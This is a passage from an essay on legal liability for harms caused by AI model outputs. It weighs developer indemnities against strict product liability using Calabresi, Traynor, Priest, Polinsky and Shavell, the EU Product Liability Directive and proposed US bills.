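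Suppose that 1,000 businesses use a model to write maintenance guides, and that it sometimes leaves out the instruction to cut the power. As a result, one electrician a year suffers an injury costing $2 million. The developer could fix the fault for $200,000 a year, or each business could pay an engineer $1,000 to check its guides. If the businesses bear the loss, each will pay for the check, because it avoids an expected loss of $2,000. The checks prevent the injuries, but they cost $1 million in total, while the developer's fix would have cost $200,000.

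Calabresi accepted that courts would sometimes choose the wrong party to bear the loss. In doubtful cases, he suggested placing the loss on whoever could most easily pay someone else to prevent it. A large customer might negotiate with the developer over a fault in the model, but an electrician who doesn't know that a model wrote the guide can't.

Output indemnities meet Calabresi's test fairly well when a model copies text that only the developer could have removed from the training data. For injuries, the contracts can place the loss on the wrong party. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement would make the customers reimburse it for the electrician's claims, although OpenAI could prevent the injuries for a fifth of what the checks would cost the customers.

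Traynor argued for spreading losses because an injury can overwhelm one person, while a manufacturer can insure against it and add the cost to its prices. The $2 million would ruin most electricians, but split among the 1,000 businesses it comes to $2,000 a year each. An indemnity also spreads losses, but only the customer's. That matters a lot to a small company facing a $500,000 lawsuit and very little to a bank.

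The fairness argument is that accidents are a predictable by-product of a planned activity, so the business that profits from the activity should pay for them. Traynor added that manufacturers use advertising to persuade people to trust products they can't inspect. Fairness is the weakest argument for an indemnity, because the developer owes it to a paying customer and it gives the injured person no additional right to compensation.

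### When an indemnity helps a bystander

Even a much broader indemnity would often give a bystander nothing. Suppose that a developer indemnified its customers for injuries without a cap, and that a faulty guide then cost an electrician $2 million. The table shows what the electrician would receive, assuming that the developer has the money:

| The customer's position | No indemnity | Indemnity for injuries | Developer liable by law |
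|---|---|---|---|
| Liable and able to pay | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Liable, but has only $500,000 | $500,000 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Not liable | $0 | $0 | $2 million |

The indemnity helps only if the customer owes the money and can't pay it. Even then, a bankrupt customer may have nothing to claim if the developer promised only to reimburse what the customer has already paid. In the last row, the customer might have had a competent engineer check the guide, in which case a court wouldn't find the customer negligent and the electrician could sue only the developer.

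The developer also writes the indemnity and can change or withdraw it, as Amazon's cloud business did with its patent indemnity for media services. A company can't change a statute by itself with 30 days' notice to its customers, though legislatures can withdraw protection too. Congress, for example, has limited liability for light aircraft and childhood vaccines.

A victim who sues under product liability law has to prove that a product was defective, which a customer with an indemnity doesn't have to do. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, point out that this requirement makes "strict" product liability a misleading name. For a design defect, the victim usually has to show that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. Most of an AI model's flaws are design flaws, so even if the court accepts that a model is a product, the electrician might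 need experts to explain how the developer could have trained or tested it differently.

### Priest's objections

Strict liability spread through American courts within about a decade. George Priest, a legal scholar who also studied warranties, traced its success to a consensus among law professors. In *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability*, Pushaw (2025) recounts and defends Priest's history.

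The turning point was Section 402A, a model rule that the American Law Institute approved in 1964 and 14 states adopted within three years. William Prosser, who led the drafting, cited 40 cases as evidence that courts were already moving towards strict liability. Priest checked the cases and found that only three clearly supported the rule and five more possibly did.

Priest also argued that the drafters had been thinking of manufacturing defects, such as one bad bottle in a batch. Of the 54 examples in their comments, 51 involved such defects. Courts then extended the rule to designs and warnings. In Priest's view, the theory had no natural limit, because a manufacturer can nearly always spread a loss more widely than the victim can, whatever caused the accident. According to Pushaw, the legal scholar Gregory Keating praises Priest's history but questions whether the theory leads to unlimited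 liability.

The history weakens any claim that strict liability rests on long experience in the courts, but it doesn't show that the rule was a mistake. Although few judges agreed with Traynor in 1964, his argument depends on whether manufacturers can prevent injuries.

Priest's objection about insurance is more practical. In the mid-1980s, insurers sharply raised their prices for liability cover or stopped selling it. *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis* reports that the premium for Mississauga, Ontario, doubled while its cover fell from $15 million to $7 million. Cover for Hartford, Connecticut, fell from $31 million to $4 million.

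In a 1987 article, Priest blamed the growth of liability for the insurance crisis of the mid-1980s. A manufacturer that must pay for injuries is in effect selling insurance with every product, and it charges all its customers the same premium. Suppose a surgeon and a cleaner buy the same ladder, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall that keeps them off work for a month. The surgeon would lose $40,000 and the cleaner $3,000. The manufacturer has to add an average of $21.50 to the price, so the cleaner pays $21.50 for cover worth $3. This leads to adverse selection, because buyers with low expected losses have a reason to leave the pool. Priest thought people would do better to buy their own insurance.

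One reply is that the insurance crisis had several causes. *The Causes of the Insurance Crisis* considers four common explanations and finds that none fully accounts for it, though it calls the legal climate the principal long-term cause. Another reply, from the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Kyle Logue, is that people who buy their own insurance have less reason to pay for a safer product. If the manufacturer is liable instead, the price of a ladder includes the cost of falls.

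Insurers have already begun excluding AI from their policies, though no legislature has yet imposed general strict liability on AI developers. If Priest is right, such a law could make cover even scarcer. A large developer could probably manage without it, since it pays most claims from its own money, but smaller developers would find that harder.

### Whether product liability makes products safer

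Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that liability to customers often isn't worth what it costs. They count as its benefit only the safety it adds beyond what market forces and regulation already achieve. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982, and Audi's US sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves. Companies with this much to lose have a strong reason to be careful even if nobody can sue them. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* similarly argues that liability should be used only selectively.

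High legal costs weigh against making producers liable by law. Polinsky and Shavell also note that many victims have other sources of compensation. When their paper was written, about 85% of Americans had health insurance, though Polinsky and Shavell could confirm disability cover for only about a third of workers. An electrician who lost two fingers might have the surgery paid for and still lose most of a year's income.

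Their evidence on safety comes mainly from three industries in which liability grew quickly:

| Product | Growth in liability | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Light aircraft | Industry's liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | Fatal accident rate fell more slowly than before |
| Cars | Liability expanded during 1950–1988 | No detectable reduction in deaths |
| Vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | Lawsuits rose from 2 a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987 | Vaccine stayed essentially the same |

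John Graham's car study also examined five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which could explode in a crash. Graham concluded that manufacturers acted mainly to protect their reputations and satisfy regulators. Liability wasn't necessary for any of the improvements, though it may have sped up some, partly because lawsuits attracted publicity.

Liability can even make a product more dangerous to use. One study that Polinsky and Shavell cite found that liability raised the accident rate of light aircraft because it made new planes more expensive, so people kept flying old ones. In 1994 Congress ended most manufacturers' liability for light aircraft more than 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok later found that a plane's chance of an accident fell by roughly 14% when its manufacturer stopped being liable. Owners took more precautions, such as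 filing flight plans and making fewer night flights, which is some of the best evidence for moral hazard among users.

Goldberg and Zipursky call the evidence in *The Uneasy Case* "surprisingly scant" and doubt that any body of law could pass its test. They say its argument would justify abolishing even the right to sue a careless manufacturer, and that it leaves out the principle that people should be able to hold a company accountable for wrongly injuring them. Polinsky and Shavell stand by their conclusion in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*. They leave fairness out of their analysis, as economists usually do, so a reader who cares about fairness could accept all their figures and still want product liability law.

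The figures compare more liability with less, so they don't show what would happen with none. Aircraft safety may have improved more slowly after 1970 because manufacturers had already made the easiest improvements. Polinsky and Shavell concede that the literature is small, and that market forces and regulation may be unusually strong in these three industries.

Evidence from workplaces is more favourable to compulsory liability. Keating's *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability* begins its history of the theory with the workers' compensation acts, which made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault. The economists Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi estimated that US workplace deaths would be more than a fifth higher without workers' compensation. Large employers' premiums depend on their own record of claims, so preventing an injury saves them money.

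Like firms in the three industries, AI developers risk losing customers over any failure that is easy to see, because journalists report the failures of popular models as eagerly as they did the Tylenol deaths. But Congress has given no agency the kind of power over AI models that the Federal Aviation Administration has over aircraft. Polinsky and Shavell also accept that market forces are weak when harm is rare, delayed or hard to trace to the product, and harm from a chatbot's bad advice is often all three. Their case against liability is therefore weaker for AI than for planes.

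### Harm to people who aren't customers

Polinsky and Shavell limit their argument to a company's own customers. A pizzeria loses business if its pizzas poison people, but probably not if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. When the tanker Exxon Valdez caused a huge oil spill in Alaska in 1989, Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the spill to $23.6 billion in the next. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers.

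The formula for a developer's incentive, s + m(1 − s), gives the same result. If the victims are strangers who can't recover from any user, users bear none of the loss and won't pay for more safety. That makes m zero, so the incentive is just s, the developer's share of the loss. With the costs in the earlier example, the developer would spend $2 million on safety if the law made it pay for half of the harm to strangers. With an indemnity instead, it would spend nothing, because no user owes these victims anything.

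Voluntary indemnities thus cover business customers, for whom liability adds the least protection because they can already compare products, bargain and switch developers. A hospital that loses its records to malware written with a model has none of these options. Regulation, like liability, can protect such third parties, as it did when California suspended Cruise's robotaxi permits.

### New liability laws for AI

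The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective but doesn't have to show that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume the defect. The company can't use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person, so a disclaimer like Chrysler's would have no effect.

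The directive covers almost none of the same losses as an output indemnity. It compensates individuals for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. Of the four claims against the payroll company, the indemnities could cover only the one over the copied code, and the directive could cover only the one for the electrician's injury. Neither covers the defamed accountant's claim or the claim over the agent's $36,000 overpayment.

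Even the electrician's claim would be uncertain. According to the directive's preamble, information such as the content of an e-book isn't a product. A court would have to decide whether the missing step was a defect in the model or just wrong information in a document.

The ban on contracting out also seems to allow a developer to make its customer reimburse it, because the ban protects only the injured person. If a developer owed an electrician €2 million and its contract made the customer reimburse that sum, the electrician would still receive the full amount. The developer would have little more reason to fix the model than before, unless the customer couldn't pay.

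The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the U.S. Congress, would make developers liable for losses that their models' unintended actions cause to third parties, which voluntary indemnities don't cover. A bill in Illinois would instead offer developers a shield against liability. For harm to third parties, a complete shield would cut the developer's share of the loss to zero, and market forces would do little to replace the lost incentive to invest in safety.

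In 1986, Congress shielded vaccine makers from many lawsuits but also set up a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines. A similar fund for AI could spread losses without making each victim prove a defect. It would encourage prevention only if careful developers paid less into it.

### Substitute or standard

Voluntary promises could reduce the demand for laws like these. The businesses that buy AI have lawyers and lobbyists, and a copyright indemnity removes the legal risk that worried them most. Most bystanders don't know they will be harmed until the accident happens, so they can't organise in advance. A developer can also cite its indemnities as evidence that the industry already takes responsibility. Volvo asked for national rules alongside its pledge, which suggests that companies see such promises as useful when negotiating with governments.

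Promises can also support the case for a law. Traynor noted that manufacturers had encouraged the public's trust partly by replacing defective products and giving refunds, and he argued that their legal obligations should grow with that trust. Similarly, an AI developer that offers an uncapped indemnity for copyright claims will find it harder to argue that uncapped liability is unaffordable in principle. It can still argue, and insurers would agree, that injuries are less predictable than copyright claims and could cost far more.

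Nobody appears to have measured either effect. The indemnities are more likely to set a standard for contracts than for injury law, because they contain no terms on injuries for a legislature to copy. If they keep business customers from calling for a new law, that effect may not last. A company that had to compensate an injured electrician and then pay the developer's legal bill would have good reason to support a law that made the developer pay.
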